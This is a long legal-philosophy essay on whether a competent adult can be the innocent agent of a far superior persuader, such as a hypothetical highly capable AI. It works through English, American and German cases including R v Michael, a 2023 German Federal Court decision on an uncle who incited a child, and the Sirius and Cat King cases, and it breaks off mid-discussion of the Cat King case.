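# Can a competent adult be the innocent agent of a far superior persuader?

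## When the law treats a person as someone else's instrument

Under the criminal law doctrine of innocent agency, someone who gets a small child, a person with a serious mental disorder or a deceived adult to carry out the physical part of a crime is treated as having committed it. Lawyers call the person who carries it out an innocent agent or an instrument. The doctrine is old and its results are mostly uncontroversial, but it is less clear why that person counts as an instrument. Perhaps their abilities fall below a fixed level that any adult of sound mind reaches, or perhaps they fall far enough below the abilities of whoever is influencing them. Between humans, the two explanations nearly always pick out the same people. They would stop doing so if an AI system became so much better than people at reasoning and argument that the gap between it and a sane adult was roughly like the gap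 between an adult and a child.

### R v Michael

The standard English case is *R v Michael* (1840). Catherine Michael wanted her nine-month-old son George dead. She gave his nurse, Sarah Stephens, about an ounce of laudanum (opium dissolved in alcohol), called it medicine, and told her to give the baby a teaspoonful every night. Stephens didn't think the baby needed medicine and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. Several days later, while she was out, her five-year-old son found it and gave George a large dose, which killed him. Most of these details come from a Lexplug student brief mistitled *People v. Acosta*. *11.3 Innocent agency*, part of the Australian Attorney-General's Department's guide to the federal criminal code, outlines the same facts.

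The jury found Michael guilty of murder. The trial judge postponed judgment and asked the senior judges whether she had "administered" the poison, since she was not with the baby when he swallowed it. According to another student brief, Legum's *R. v. Michael 173 ER 867*, she argued that the other child had caused the death. The judges disagreed and treated that child's act as hers, as if she had given the poison herself.

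Catherine Michael is the principal here, the person whom the law treats as having committed the crime. The boy is her innocent agent, which means that he did the act but is guilty of nothing, and the law attributes what he did to her. If she had instead told an adult friend what was in the bottle, and the friend had agreed to pour the dose, the friend would be the principal. Michael would be an accomplice, someone who encourages or helps a crime that the law treats as another person's act. She would hardly be treated more leniently. *Accomplice Liability* (Capps, 2020), a philosophy dissertation, explains that American law generally finds principal and accomplice guilty of the same crime and leaves any difference in blame to sentencing.

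The label also matters because of the orthodox rule, set out in Lanham's *Accomplices, Principals and Causation* (1980), that an instigator is liable as a secondary party only if the perpetrator is guilty too. A five-year-old can't be guilty, so under that rule Michael could not be an accomplice. Innocent agency makes her liable as the principal instead.

*Michael* is a slightly odd case to build a doctrine on, because the defendant never tried to use the boy. She chose Stephens, a competent adult, who didn't do as she was asked. The boy was too young to be guilty and also didn't know that the bottle held poison, so we can't tell from the case which of those facts made him an innocent agent.

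### Ignorance, incapacity and compulsion

Lawyers usually give one of three reasons for calling the person who carried out the act innocent: that person didn't know the facts, lacked the capacity for guilt, or was forced to act.

Even a capable adult can be an innocent agent through ignorance. The Attorney-General's Department gives the examples of a dupe who fetches another man's goods from a storeroom at a thief's request and a traveller who unwittingly carries a drug into Australia. In the drug case, the importer's offence is complete as soon as the carrier enters the country. An older example is *Rex v Saunders and Archer* (1573), in which a man who meant to kill his wife gave her a poisoned apple. She knew nothing of the poison and gave the apple to her daughter, who ate it and died. The wife was innocent, and the husband was guilty of murdering the girl even though he had never wanted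 her to have the apple.

Incapacity covers people who may know what is in the bottle but whom the law regards as too young or too mentally disordered to be held responsible for what they do. The Australian guide mentions insanity. Compulsion covers people with ordinary minds who know what they are doing. If the thief threatens someone into fetching the goods from the storeroom, the law treats the fetching as the thief's act, just as it does when the thief dupes someone into it.

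Lanham gives an example in which ignorance and compulsion work together. A forces B to give false evidence against a defendant in a capital trial, and the court convicts and executes him. If the threats excuse B completely, A could be the murderer, and everyone from B to the executioner, including the judge and the jurors, would be A's innocent agent. However able the judge is, he is still an instrument because he believed the false evidence.

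So a competent adult can be an innocent agent, and a lie or a threat is enough to make them one. (A competent adult here has no disorder or impairment that would ordinarily excuse them or invalidate their decisions.) The open question is about adults who know what they are doing. Suppose a nurse knows that the bottle holds poison and what it will do to the baby. Nobody has threatened her, but she gives the dose because someone much cleverer has talked her into it. Is she a murderer with an accomplice, or in the same position as the five-year-old?

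Statutes don't settle whether a competent adult can be an innocent agent, but some leave more room for it than others. The Model Penal Code, a template published by the American Law Institute in 1962 and used by many states, makes a person answerable for another's conduct if, with the state of mind that the offence requires, he causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to engage in it (§2.06(2)(a)). It doesn't list who counts as innocent or irresponsible. Guam's version, which appears in PolicyRisk's *Guilt Established by Causing or Aiding Innocent Party in Commission of Crime*, says "innocent or non-responsible person" and also covers someone who aids such a person. The drafters' comment contrasts this general principle with California Penal Code §31, which names specific categories: children under 14, people with serious mental disorders (described in older, cruder terms), people who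 are drunk and people under duress.

The open wording probably differs less from the Californian list than it first appears to. Read literally, it could cover an adult outclassed by a superior mind, which the list could not. But "irresponsible" most naturally refers to people whom another part of the same code excuses, and Guam's cross-references are to its sections on juveniles, intoxication, duress and mental illness, which is nearly California's list. Parts of the Californian list also depend on what one person has done to another, and not only on what sort of person someone is. The duress clause does, and so does the drunkenness clause, which is aimed at those who get another person drunk by "fraud, contrivance, or force" so that he will commit a crime. American law therefore already has forms of innocence that depend on a relationship, but none that depends on a difference in ability.

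### What a free act does to attribution

Why should any of this affect whose act it was? Michael wanted the death and started the events that led to it, and the same would be true if a friend had knowingly poured the dose.

Most English lawyers start from the account in *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Hart and Honoré argue that people tracing a harm back to its cause tend to stop at a voluntary human act. In one of their examples, a man drops a lit cigarette into bracken. If a breeze fans the flames and the forest burns, he has burned it down. But if the fire is about to die out and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on it, the stranger has burned the forest down, even though there would have been no fire without the cigarette. Pouring the petrol is an intervening act, a later human act that stops an earlier person's conduct from counting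 as the legal cause of the outcome. English courts ask whether the later act was "free, deliberate and informed". These criteria match the grounds of innocence fairly well, since a threatened person's act isn't free, a deceived person's isn't informed, and a small child's arguably isn't deliberate in the relevant sense.

Hart and Honoré also thought that persuading someone differs in kind from pushing an object. A persuader offers reasons, and the other person makes them their own by acting on them. In drink-driving cases, for example, the Attorney-General's Department says that a passenger who plies a driver with drinks aids and abets the driver's offence, but a passenger who secretly spikes the drinks procures it, which means bringing it about. The driver's blood alcohol level may be the same in both cases. In a footnote, the department cites the criminal lawyer J. C. Smith's summary of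 the cases, which is that procuring requires causation but no agreement, while abetting and counselling require agreement but no causation.

Sanford Kadish, an American criminal law scholar, used this idea in a 1985 article to explain why the law has a category of accomplices. Capps illustrates his reasoning with a theft. Alice pays Peter to slip Violet's wallet into Alice's purse while Alice distracts Violet. Alice's actions contribute to the loss of the wallet, but Peter then takes it voluntarily, which breaks the chain of causation between her and the loss. She therefore hasn't committed theft herself, and convicting her requires another basis, which is that she helped Peter commit it. If Peter instead sends a drone he has programmed to grab the wallet, he has committed theft, because the drone makes no choice that could break the chain between him and the loss.

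If this is right, it is a serious obstacle to treating a persuaded adult as an instrument, because it makes the strength of the influence irrelevant. An experienced pickpocket might be more reliable than a cheap drone, and if he accepts every job he is offered, Alice can be practically certain of getting the wallet. But he still chooses to take it, so she is still an accomplice. By the same reasoning, if a persuader succeeds with 99 adults out of 100, those 99 are principals. Anyone who wants to call them innocent agents has to show that the persuader took away their freedom or their understanding, and a high success rate doesn't show that.

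Capps doubts that a voluntary act should block attribution. He grants that a drone and a human being differ in an important way, but he doesn't see why that difference should decide who committed the crime. His evidence is the response to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who accused President Truman of committing massacres by ordering the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. As far as Capps knows, the many people who objected all disputed the word "massacre", and nobody seriously argued that the pilots, rather than Truman, had committed the massacres. He adds that Kadish himself set out an argument for the blocking rule but withheld judgment on its merits.

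The Truman example is good evidence that some free acts don't block attribution, but weaker evidence that none do, since a president at the head of a chain of command is a special case. If someone reads a political pamphlet and then bombs a building, few people would say that the pamphlet's writer bombed it. Capps goes further in *Rethinking Accomplice Liability*, a later law review article, and argues that the law should judge every accomplice by her own acts and state of mind, on the ground that people are morally responsible only for what they themselves do. He acknowledges that no American jurisdiction has gone that far.

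If one did, the persuader would be fully guilty for what the persuader did, and courts would no longer need to describe anyone as a tool in order to convict. They would still have to decide whether the person who was talked into it is guilty as well. Existing law sometimes separates these questions already. Under the Australian code, prosecutors can rely on "innocent agency" without proving that the agent was innocent, and the German category of indirect perpetration can apply even when the person used as an instrument is guilty. Someone is an innocent agent in the full sense only if the act belongs to the person behind it and the one who performed it is not guilty.

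### Is innocent agency just causation?

Some lawyers think the doctrine is unnecessary. If murder is causing a death with the required intent, and a five-year-old's act doesn't interrupt causation, then Michael caused her son's death and can be convicted of murder without treating the five-year-old as her agent.

Two criminal lawyers debated the doctrine of innocent agency in the same issue of a journal. Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, defends it, provided that courts use it only where they can properly regard the agent's act as the instigator's. For him, the doctrine's purpose is to make the instigator the perpetrator. Otherwise, Michael would have to be called an accessory to the boy's crime, and the boy committed none. Where the doctrine doesn't apply, courts can use ordinary causal reasoning, and Williams sees no need to choose between the two. Alldridge (1992), in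 *Common Sense, Innocent Agency, and Causation*, replies that existing law doesn't need the doctrine. English procedure lets prosecutors charge an accessory as if he were the perpetrator, but that rule covers only charging, and someone must still have committed the crime. He also objects that the version in the draft Criminal Code for England and Wales stretches words far beyond their natural sense.

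The objection about words has some force. "Kill" fits anyone who brings about a death, so causation is enough to explain *Michael*. Other offences are defined more narrowly. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a man who uses threats to make a public official abuse her office. The code attributes her conduct to him, but only officials can commit the offence and he isn't one, so he is not guilty of it. Courts have sometimes reached the opposite result. In *R v Cogan and Leak* (1976) the English Court of Appeal held a husband liable for rape after he forced his wife to have intercourse with another man, who believed that she consented. At the time, a husband could not be convicted of raping his wife himself. Lanham finds causation, innocent agency and aiding and abetting mixed together as grounds for the decision, so the judges seem to have been surer of the result than of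 its legal basis.

The dispute matters for knowing adults only because the causal view leaves an opening, however narrow, to argue that the influencer's superiority could matter. A doctrine about types of agent invites a list of those types, and nobody's list includes sane, informed adults. The causal view needs no list, since it depends on the quality of a particular act by a particular person under a particular influence.

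Lanham comes closest to treating a competent adult as someone else's instrument. He argues that an instigator's contribution can become so dominant that he is no longer an accessory but a principal who caused the crime, even though someone else did the act. Dominance is a relation between two people, and some of his authorities involve victims who knew what they were doing. Edward Hyde East, an early writer on English criminal law, thought that anyone who persuades another person to kill himself is guilty of murder. An American court held in 1903 that a person could be liable for a suicide carried out at their will or direction, and a South African appeal court reached a similar result in 1970.

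These authorities are weaker support than they seem. Courts had a practical motive for relying on causation, because an accomplice needs a principal and suicide was either not a crime or a crime whose perpetrator could no longer be convicted. As Lanham describes them, none of the decisions depended on comparing the two people's abilities. Lanham himself worries that they may go too far, and he cites the Model Penal Code's narrower rule, which treats causing a suicide as homicide only when someone does it on purpose and by force, duress or deception. Under that rule, using argument alone to persuade an informed adult isn't homicide.

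### The threshold view and the relative view

People disagree about what makes a person incapable. On the threshold view, a person is incapable only if their abilities fall below a fixed level, whoever is influencing them. On the relative view, a person can be incapable in relation to a particular influencer if the gap between their abilities is large enough.

Suppose, as a simplification, that ability is a single number. Let $a$ be the persuaded person's ability, $p$ the persuader's, and $t$ a fixed threshold. On the threshold view, a person is incapable only if $a < t$, and the persuader's ability doesn't matter. On the relative view, a person can be incapable towards a particular persuader if $p - a$ is large enough, even when $a$ is well above $t$. If changing only the persuader, with the same person and the same decision, can change the verdict on the person's capacity, then the verdict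 rests on the relative view.

A threshold can vary with the task. The law might require more understanding from someone consenting to surgery than from someone buying a bicycle, and this would still be a threshold view as long as the surgeon's brilliance made no difference. The relative view can also include a minimum level of capacity. Its defenders can agree that a five-year-old is incapable in relation to everyone, and add that some adults are incapable in relation to someone. Such an adult could still be capable in general, and could sign a valid lease on the same day that she acts as a superior persuader's instrument.

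The relative view threatens to excuse too many people, because clever people often talk less clever people into crimes. A court that accepted it would have to say how wide a gap is enough, and defendants would presumably claim to be unusually easy to outwit. The threshold view avoids this problem and treats adults as equals before the law. But it implies that no persuader, however powerful, could make an instrument of an informed adult by reasoning alone. That is hard to reconcile with one common explanation of why we excuse children, which is that an adult can lead them almost anywhere. This explanation depends on the adult's abilities as well as the child's. A fixed level makes more sense if we excuse children because they can't grasp what killing is. Ordinary cases don't help us choose between the two views, since nearly everyone below the fixed level is also far less capable than the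 person using them.

### Facts, ability and emotional hold

A persuader can have at least three different advantages, and people can easily credit superior ability for a success that something else caused. A useful way to distinguish the advantages is to ask what would remove each one.

Catherine Michael's advantage over the nurse, Stephens, was that she knew the bottle contained poison. She may have been no cleverer than Stephens, and she would have lost that advantage if anyone had told Stephens what was in the bottle. The law already deals with this kind of advantage under ignorance.

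A capability gap is a difference in how well two parties can reason, model each other and argue. Extra facts don't reliably make up for it, because the problem is the weaker party's limited ability to use them. An independent adviser as able as the persuader might make up for it. In chess, for example, a grandmaster and a beginner both see the whole board and neither can coerce the other, but the beginner still walks into a checkmate that the grandmaster saw ten moves earlier.

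A persuader may also have an emotional or social hold on someone, through love, fear of abandonment, loyalty, dependence or the habit of obeying. Such a persuader needn't be clever. A dim and frightening father can get more out of his adult son than a brilliant stranger could. The remedy, if there is one, is distance and time. At the extreme, such a hold amounts to compulsion, but many such holds fall well short of any threat that a court would recognise.

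The chess example counts against the relative view, since nobody thinks the grandmaster moved the beginner's pieces. A defender might answer that the beginner at least knows his opponent is trying to beat him, whereas someone listening to a persuader often takes them for a friend. That is a fair point, but it means the listener doesn't know the persuader's real aim, so the case may belong under ignorance. In the Field case, English judges had to decide whether a hidden purpose can undermine a choice in this way. A clean test of the relative view would need a persuader who conceals nothing relevant, threatens nobody, has no hold on the listener, and wins by reasoning alone. Such cases are rare among human beings. Children may come nearest, because an adult can sometimes talk a child into a crime without lying, and courts have had to decide which of these children count as instruments.

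## The boy asked to kill his mother: is a child always an instrument?

In April 2018 a woman in Germany fled to a women's shelter with her children because she feared another sexual assault by her brother-in-law. A few days later her 11-year-old son left the shelter to spend some weeks with his father. At the end of the month the brother-in-law, the boy's uncle, picked him up by car and asked him to kill his mother once he was back with her, using a sharp knife from the kitchen one evening while she was asleep. The uncle said that she had done "bad things" and showed the boy a video of a man stabbing someone. He explained that a child couldn't be punished, but that he himself would go to prison. He promised sweets, the return of some confiscated toys and a motorbike, and he let the boy choose the time. The boy pretended to agree because he was afraid that he wouldn't see his mother again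 if he refused. He got back to her in mid-July and told her at once.

This is fairly close to a case in which an adult talks a child into a crime without lying. The uncle hid neither the act nor the fact that it was a crime, but because of the bribes, it isn't a pure test of superior reasoning.

Under section 19 of the German criminal code, nobody under 14 can be guilty of an offence. In German law, committing a crime "through another person" is called indirect perpetration, and a young child is a standard example of the person used. The regional court in Kiel convicted the uncle of attempted murder through the boy. On 13 September 2023, Germany's Federal Court of Justice replaced that conviction with one for attempted incitement to murder (BGH 2023, 5 StR 200/23). Under that verdict, the planned killing would have been the boy's own act, and the uncle was a would-be accomplice.

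### Why the label decided the case

German law punishes attempted incitement to a serious crime as soon as the inciter starts talking, but it punishes a perpetrator, including one who acts through someone else, only once an attempt has begun. According to the BGH, a perpetrator who acts through someone else usually begins the attempt when he has finished influencing that person and lets them go, expecting them to act soon. The uncle expected his nephew to return to the shelter some days later and then choose when to act, so no attempt had begun.

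If the boy was an instrument, the uncle wasn't guilty of attempted murder. On the prevailing reading of the code, he wasn't guilty of attempted incitement either, since that offence doesn't cover indirect perpetrators. Sinn (2024) points out in *Zur Abgrenzung der mittelbaren Täterschaft von der (versuchten) Anstiftung* that the possible outcomes ranged from no punishment to several years in prison. The uncle's sentence, which also covered several assaults, stayed at three years and nine months. The trial judges had already given him the minimum for the murder charge, from a sentencing range that applied under either classification.

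Eisele (2024) points out in *Strafrecht AT* that it is odd for someone with more control over a crime to be better off than someone who merely suggests it. He suspects this may be why the BGH didn't want to treat every child as an instrument. If he is right, the decision is slightly weaker evidence about the nature of control, because the judges had a practical reason to find no control.

### What the judges looked for

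The BGH asked whether the uncle had actual control (*Tatherrschaft*), which means steering what happens through another person rather than merely prompting it. There is no rigid rule, so judges have to look at the whole case. The most important question is whether the child is mature enough to see that the proposed act is wrong and to behave accordingly. If not, the adult who prompts the act will normally have control. The judges expected nearly all children to lack this maturity, but thought that a particular child's maturity, the way the adult influenced him or the obviousness of the wrong could lead to a different result.

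All three counted against control here. The uncle didn't doubt that his nephew was mature enough to see that killing his own mother was wrong, and few wrongs are more obvious. He didn't try to disguise the wrong, and even drew attention to it by saying that he would go to prison if he killed her himself. His contact with the boy was short, and he left the timing and details to him. The killing was supposed to happen in a shelter whose location the uncle didn't know and where he could have no influence.

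The finding about the boy's maturity concerns what his uncle believed. Since nobody had carried out the plan, the judges assessed it as the uncle had pictured it and didn't need to establish how much the boy understood. Eisele thinks one can doubt that an 11-year-old fully grasped what his uncle was asking. Because the judges were assessing the uncle's picture of the plan, the boy's refusal didn't affect the legal analysis of control either. It does suggest that the uncle had less influence than he thought, since the boy was frightened and had been offered a motorbike, yet still fooled him.

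None of these factors depends on how the uncle's intelligence compares with the boy's. Maturity depends on the child and the act, so it would be the same whoever asked him. The manner of influence depends on the adult's conduct, not his ability. If another uncle, no cleverer than this one, had told the same boy that the knife was a stage prop, dictated the time and waited outside the door, the judges might well have found that he had control. So although control is a relation between two people in this decision, that doesn't commit the BGH to the relative view.

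### Does the age limit itself give the adult control?

Most German commentators had thought that a child is always an instrument. Claus Roxin, the scholar most closely associated with the theory of actual control, held that anyone who prompts a child under 14 to commit a crime is always an indirect perpetrator. In the passage that Sinn quotes, Roxin argues that the legislature spares children punishment because they are never mature enough to see the wrong and act on that insight. In his view, the adult therefore has more control, because only he can shape the event with its harmful social meaning in mind. The child can't grasp that meaning or oppose it with a will of his own.

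Talk of a higher level gives the relative view little support, although the two sound alike. The adult understands something the child doesn't, but every ordinary adult understands it too, so a much cleverer persuader would have no such advantage over a sane adult who knows what killing is. Roxin's premise is also untrue of some 13-year-olds. Sinn reads him as applying the rule to them anyway, in which case the law treats the adult as superior when he may not be.

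Some scholars readily accept that the law assigns it. They regard anyone who brings about a crime without a responsible person stepping in between as its perpetrator, a view that resembles Hart and Honoré's account of free intervening acts. Ingeborg Puppe, whose argument the BGH summarises, argues that in real life the difference between fully responsible people and irresponsible instruments is one of degree, so only a legal criterion can draw a sharp line. Baryshevtseva and Schneider report in *Böser Onkel* (2024) that some writers would call the adult a perpetrator even if the child had decided on the crime alone and the adult had only helped.

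The opposing camp treats a child as an instrument only if that particular child actually lacked insight or self-control. It could point to a 1927 Imperial Court decision about a grandfather who had got his 13-year-old grandson to start a fire. The court treated this as incitement because the boy had understood enough of what he was doing, even if perhaps not everything. In 1969 the BGH heard the case of a man who had tried to persuade a 13-year-old to kill a woman, but it decided the case on the man's own intentions and left the general question open.

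Sinn's argument for the second camp is, I think, better put as a question about what the age limit is for.

The age limit saves courts from commissioning expert reports on every young suspect and protects children from punishments that might harm their development. It also expresses a consensus that children aren't yet full members of the legal community. These reasons concern the child's relation to the criminal law, and Sinn objects that nobody has explained why the limit should also create a relation between the child and whoever prompted him. To commit a crime "through" someone, a person has to gain power over them, and an uncle doesn't gain it just because the child is under the age limit. In his footnotes, Sinn lists a 2020 textbook he co-wrote among the works that take the opposing view.

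The age of criminal responsibility varies between countries, which supports his view. It is 10 in England, 12 in Scotland and 14 in Germany, according to the law firm Stuart Miller Solicitors. If the age limit itself created control, the uncle could have gained control of his nephew by taking him from England to Germany.

The BGH also argued from the history of the code. Incitement in Germany requires the other person's act to be intentional and unlawful, but not guilty. Before 1943 the act had to be punishable, and lawmakers dropped this condition partly because people who supported a crime by someone with a mental illness could otherwise go free. Courts already recognised indirect perpetration through people who lacked capacity, so if every such person had automatically been an instrument, the change would have been unnecessary. In England, by contrast, the orthodox rule that an accomplice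 needs a guilty perpetrator gave judges a strong reason to call the child an instrument.

Bode (2024), in *Anmerkung zu BGH, Beschluss vom 13.9.2023*, accuses the court of circumventing section 19. He points out that when threats excuse an adult, German lawyers infer that the person behind the threats had control, without asking how much will of his own the threatened adult had left. Why should a child's remaining will matter more? One possible answer is that the person behind the threats creates the adult's excuse, whereas the uncle did not create his nephew's excuse, which was being 11. Bode also thinks the judges undermine their own reasoning by calling the age limit irrelevant and then presuming that children nearly always have a deficit. That is less of a problem, since age can be good evidence of immaturity without settling who was in control.

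Jörg Scheinfeld raises a more important objection. His *Töten durch Zwischenschalten eines Kindes* (2024) criticises the BGH for requiring factual control, and Bode quotes a warning from Scheinfeld's earlier commentary on the code. Scheinfeld grants there that the deficits which excuse a person may also make them hard to steer, as in *Michael*, where the five-year-old did something nobody had asked him to do. But if judges took this seriously, he argues, they would also have to examine relationships between fully responsible adults. They might have to ask whether one was sexually in thrall to the other, and strongly enough to count as control. Scheinfeld regards this as a reason to reject the factual test, but a defender of the relative view could accept the consequence.

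### English children who understood the wrong

English courts don't examine the maturity of a child under ten. Under the statute, quoted in Elliott's *Criminal responsibility and Children* (2011), it is "conclusively presumed" that such a child can't be guilty. In *Walters v Lunt and another* (1951), when the limit was eight, a couple had received things taken by their seven-year-old. The court held they weren't guilty of receiving stolen goods, because a child of that age couldn't steal.

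The Law Commission's *Participating in Crime* (2007), a set of reform proposals for England and Wales, would have treated every child under ten who carries out a crime as an innocent agent. In one example, an uncle writes to his nine-year-old nephew, telling him to burn down a cricket pavilion and promising presents for him and his eight-year-old brother. The brother sees the letter and starts the fire. Under the proposals, the uncle is guilty as a principal regardless of what either boy understood.

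The commissioners did care about understanding in adults. They refused to class people acting under duress as innocent agents, partly because such people know what they are doing. In another of their examples, a nine-year-old who wants to cause serious harm shoots someone with a gun that an adult has given him. He also knows what he is doing, but under the proposals this makes no difference because he is nine. This is a very strict threshold view that uses age as a proxy for ability.

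The law used to be more flexible for older children. The legal blogger ObiterJ (2010) explains that until 1998 a court could convict a child aged ten to 13 only if the prosecution proved that the child knew the act was seriously wrong. An earlier version of this rule required proof of a mischievous intent. Alldridge (1990), in *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency*, reports remarks in *R v Manley* (1844) that a child old enough to be convicted on such proof could still be another person's innocent agent in a theft. A child who did have that intent would presumably have been the thief himself, with the adult as his accomplice.

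That would put *Manley* close to the German decision of 1927, but Alldridge considers *Manley* weak authority because the offence was so specific. It also doesn't go as far as the BGH's approach. English judges asked what the child understood in order to decide whether the child was guilty, and the adult's role followed from the answer. They didn't separately ask who was in control. Now that Parliament has abolished the presumption, an English 11-year-old who knowingly killed his mother at his uncle's request could be guilty as the principal.

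Alldridge would prefer a rule closer to German law. His example is Fagin in *Oliver Twist*, who sends out boys below the age of criminal responsibility to steal handkerchiefs. The seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale would have called Fagin an aider and abettor, but lawyers since the early nineteenth century have called him the thief. Alldridge objects that Fagin may be asleep when a boy picks a pocket, and may have had no particular handkerchief in mind. He thinks it is more accurate to say that Fagin procured the thefts, and he would let courts convict an accessory to a wrongful act even if the person who did it can't be convicted. The BGH similarly gave weight to the fact that the uncle had left the time and details to the boy.

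### Control over people who are guilty

If legal incapacity isn't enough for control, it may not be necessary either, and the BGH says that it isn't. To support its approach to children, the court cites its own earlier rulings that a fully responsible person can be someone else's tool, including those on the Cat King case and the shootings at the Berlin Wall. Whether the person who acts is a child or a fully responsible adult, their guilt or innocence doesn't settle whether someone else was in control.

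On this reasoning, a competent adult may be an instrument, but that alone does not make the adult innocent. The adults in the earlier rulings were instruments and still guilty, while the nephew would have been innocent without being an instrument if he had carried out the killing as his uncle imagined it. Proof that a vastly superior persuader actually controlled a sane adult could therefore make the persuader a principal, but the adult would need another ground for acquittal.

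The nephew's case also suggests that a persuader's superior ability matters little when the wrong is obvious. The boy didn't have to match his uncle in argument to know that he shouldn't stab his mother. Superior ability helps more when the wrong is hard to see, or when the persuader can make an obvious wrong look like a duty. In the Cat King case, an adult police officer came to believe that he had to kill.

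## The Cat King and Sirius cases: deceived adults as instruments

Section 25 of the German criminal code recognises indirect perpetration, but lawmakers deliberately left open when someone commits an offence "through another person", as Koch (2008) explains in *Grundfälle zur mittelbaren Täterschaft, § 25 I Alt. 2 StGB*. German lawyers mostly follow Roxin and sort the cases by how the person in the background gets actual control. He can deceive or coerce whoever carries out the act, or command an organisation that reliably follows his orders.

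Lawyers also call control by deception "control through superior knowledge". The person in the background knows more about the situation than the person who acts, and uses this, but need not be more intelligent. Catherine Michael tried to control the nurse in this way.

Koch doesn't think every successful lie gives the liar control. Lanham treated a judge deceived by false evidence as an instrument, and most German lawyers would agree. Koch objects that a criminal court has a duty to find out the truth and is free to weigh the evidence, so a lying witness influences its decision without controlling it. He would decide differently if the liar had tricked a police officer into making a provisional arrest, because the officer doesn't have to investigate as thoroughly. So for Koch, whether a deceived adult is an instrument depends partly on how much the law expects that adult to find out. That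 expectation depends on the adult's job and stays the same however skilful the liar is.

### A new body by Lake Geneva

The BGH decided the Sirius case in 1983 (BGHSt 32, 38). A man told a credulous woman that he came from Sirius and that she too could reach a higher level of existence if she left her body. He said a new body, an artist's, was waiting for her in a hotel on Lake Geneva. He also told her to take out life insurance and name him as the only beneficiary, so that she would have money in her new life. She believed all of it and, on his advice, did something that would normally have killed her, but she survived by chance.

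Suicide isn't an offence in Germany, so inciting someone to it isn't either. The man could therefore be guilty of a homicide offence only if he was himself the perpetrator of an attempted killing. The BGH held that he had attempted to murder the woman by using her as a tool against herself.

The decision depended on what she thought she was doing. She knew the act was dangerous, as Erkens (2009) notes in *Über Wesen und Grenze mittelbarer Täterschaft*, but she didn't mean to end her life. She expected to go on living on earth in a better body. The man knew it would kill her, and he had created her false belief to make her do it. Erkens therefore thinks her position is close to that of someone who unknowingly eats a poisoned meal.

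The woman's credulity explains why the story worked, since hardly anyone else would have believed him, but it wasn't a condition of his guilt. In BGH (2023), a decision of 25 October that year about a different man, the judges cited the Sirius judgment on this point. They said that if emotional dependence or close trust makes a victim unusually open to someone's suggestions, this doesn't excuse the person who exploits it. A sceptical physicist who somehow came to believe the same story would have been just as wrong about what the act would do and, on this reasoning, just as much an instrument.

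### Dying for a false reason

Erkens compares the Sirius case with one from 1985 in which the victim knew he would die. A woman had been having an affair for years and had come to see her husband as a nuisance. He knew about the affair and was depressed, but he loved her and wouldn't leave. One evening she suggested they end their lives together. He agreed, saying they would then stay together forever. She had never intended to die, and only he died.

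The regional court in Braunschweig convicted her of murdering her husband through his own act, because she had pretended she would die with him. The BGH agreed with the result but left open whether that pretence would have been enough. It relied on how she had managed the whole evening. She had chosen a moment when her husband was low, pressed him to act at once so he had no time to think calmly, and settled all the important details herself.

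These reasons come closer to describing skill than anything in the Sirius case. A more capable persuader would be better at judging someone's mood and choosing the moment accordingly. But the judges asked how far the wife had determined what happened, not whether she was better at this than her husband. Someone of modest ability can determine what happens when the other person is depressed and loves them.

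Erkens thinks the BGH was wrong and would have acquitted her. German scholars use two tests for such cases. Under the consent test, which most of them prefer, judges ask whether the law would have taken the victim's request to die seriously if someone else had killed him. A request based on a lie about the other person's plans might well not count as serious. Under the exculpation test, judges ask whether the law would have excused the victim if he had killed another person in the same state of mind. Being deceived about the reasons for an act doesn't excuse a killer, so under this test the deception wouldn't make the husband an instrument.

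Erkens defends the exculpation test partly because he sees no clear limit to the consent test. Someone might kill himself after hearing a lie about his wife's fidelity, the state of the world economy or the relegation of his favourite football club. Courts would have to work out how much the lie had influenced him, and Erkens doubts that they can. He also argues from consistency, since everyone agrees that someone who persuades another man to kill a political opponent by promising him paradise for it is an inciter and not the killer. Some scholars reply that the law's prohibition restrains a would-be killer but not someone considering suicide. Erkens answers that the certain harm of suicide may deter a person more than a punishment that might never come.

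His point about where to stop is strong, but so is the opposing argument that an irreversible decision should be free of such defects. Erkens himself feels that the wife deserved punishment. He would like Germany to copy the Swiss offence of leading another person to suicide for selfish reasons, which carries up to five years in prison. Courts could then punish the persuader for the persuasion itself, without having to decide whether the person who died was a tool.

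Koch is equally strict about lies that affect only the reasons for dying. In one of his examples, a doctor who is having an affair with a patient's wife falsely tells the patient that he has incurable cancer, expecting him to kill himself, and the patient does. Koch thinks the doctor lacked control, partly because such diagnoses don't regularly lead to suicide, although he is uneasy about letting the doctor go unpunished. On this view, the doctor's far greater medical knowledge and professional authority aren't enough to make the patient his instrument.

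### The officer who thought he was saving millions

The woman in the Sirius case had done nothing legally blameworthy. The Cat King case of 1988 (BGHSt 35, 347) was harder because the deceived person tried to kill somebody else. Kretschmer (2020) reprints the judgment's account of the facts in *Anmerkung zu BGHSt. 35, 347 („Katzenkönig-Fall“)*.

A police officer, R, lived with a woman, H, and a man, P, in what the judgment calls a "neurotic" web of relationships full of mysticism and false belief. H and P first made R believe that pimps and gangsters were threatening H, so he became her protector. Using acting tricks, pretended hypnosis and clairvoyance, and invented rituals, they then convinced him that a being called the Cat King had embodied evil for thousands of years and threatened the world. R believed he had been chosen to help fight it. On H and P's orders, he passed tests of courage,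 had himself baptised as a Catholic and swore eternal loyalty to H. At this stage they were only using him for their own amusement.

In mid-1986 H learned that a former boyfriend had married. Out of hatred and jealousy, she decided to have R kill the man's wife. She told R that the Cat King demanded the woman as a human sacrifice because of R's many mistakes. She said that if he didn't act soon, he would have to leave H, and the Cat King would destroy humanity, or at least millions of people. P went along with this because he wanted to get rid of a rival.

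R saw that this would be murder. He looked for a way out by appealing to the commandment against killing, but H and P told him that it didn't apply to them because they had a divine mission to save humanity. H made him swear to kill, and warned him that his soul would be damned for ever if he broke the oath. His conscience still troubled him, but he weighed one life against millions and decided to do it. On 30 July 1986 he went to the woman's flower shop, pretended to want roses and stabbed her from behind with a knife P had given him. When other people came to help her, he fled, believing that she would die, but she survived.

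The regional court gave H and P life sentences for attempted murder. It sentenced R to nine years in prison and ordered him placed in a psychiatric hospital.

### Why the officer was guilty

Unlike the woman in the Sirius case, R knew exactly what his act would do. He was mistaken about the reasons for it, and the judges first had to ask whether those reasons would have justified the killing if they had been real.

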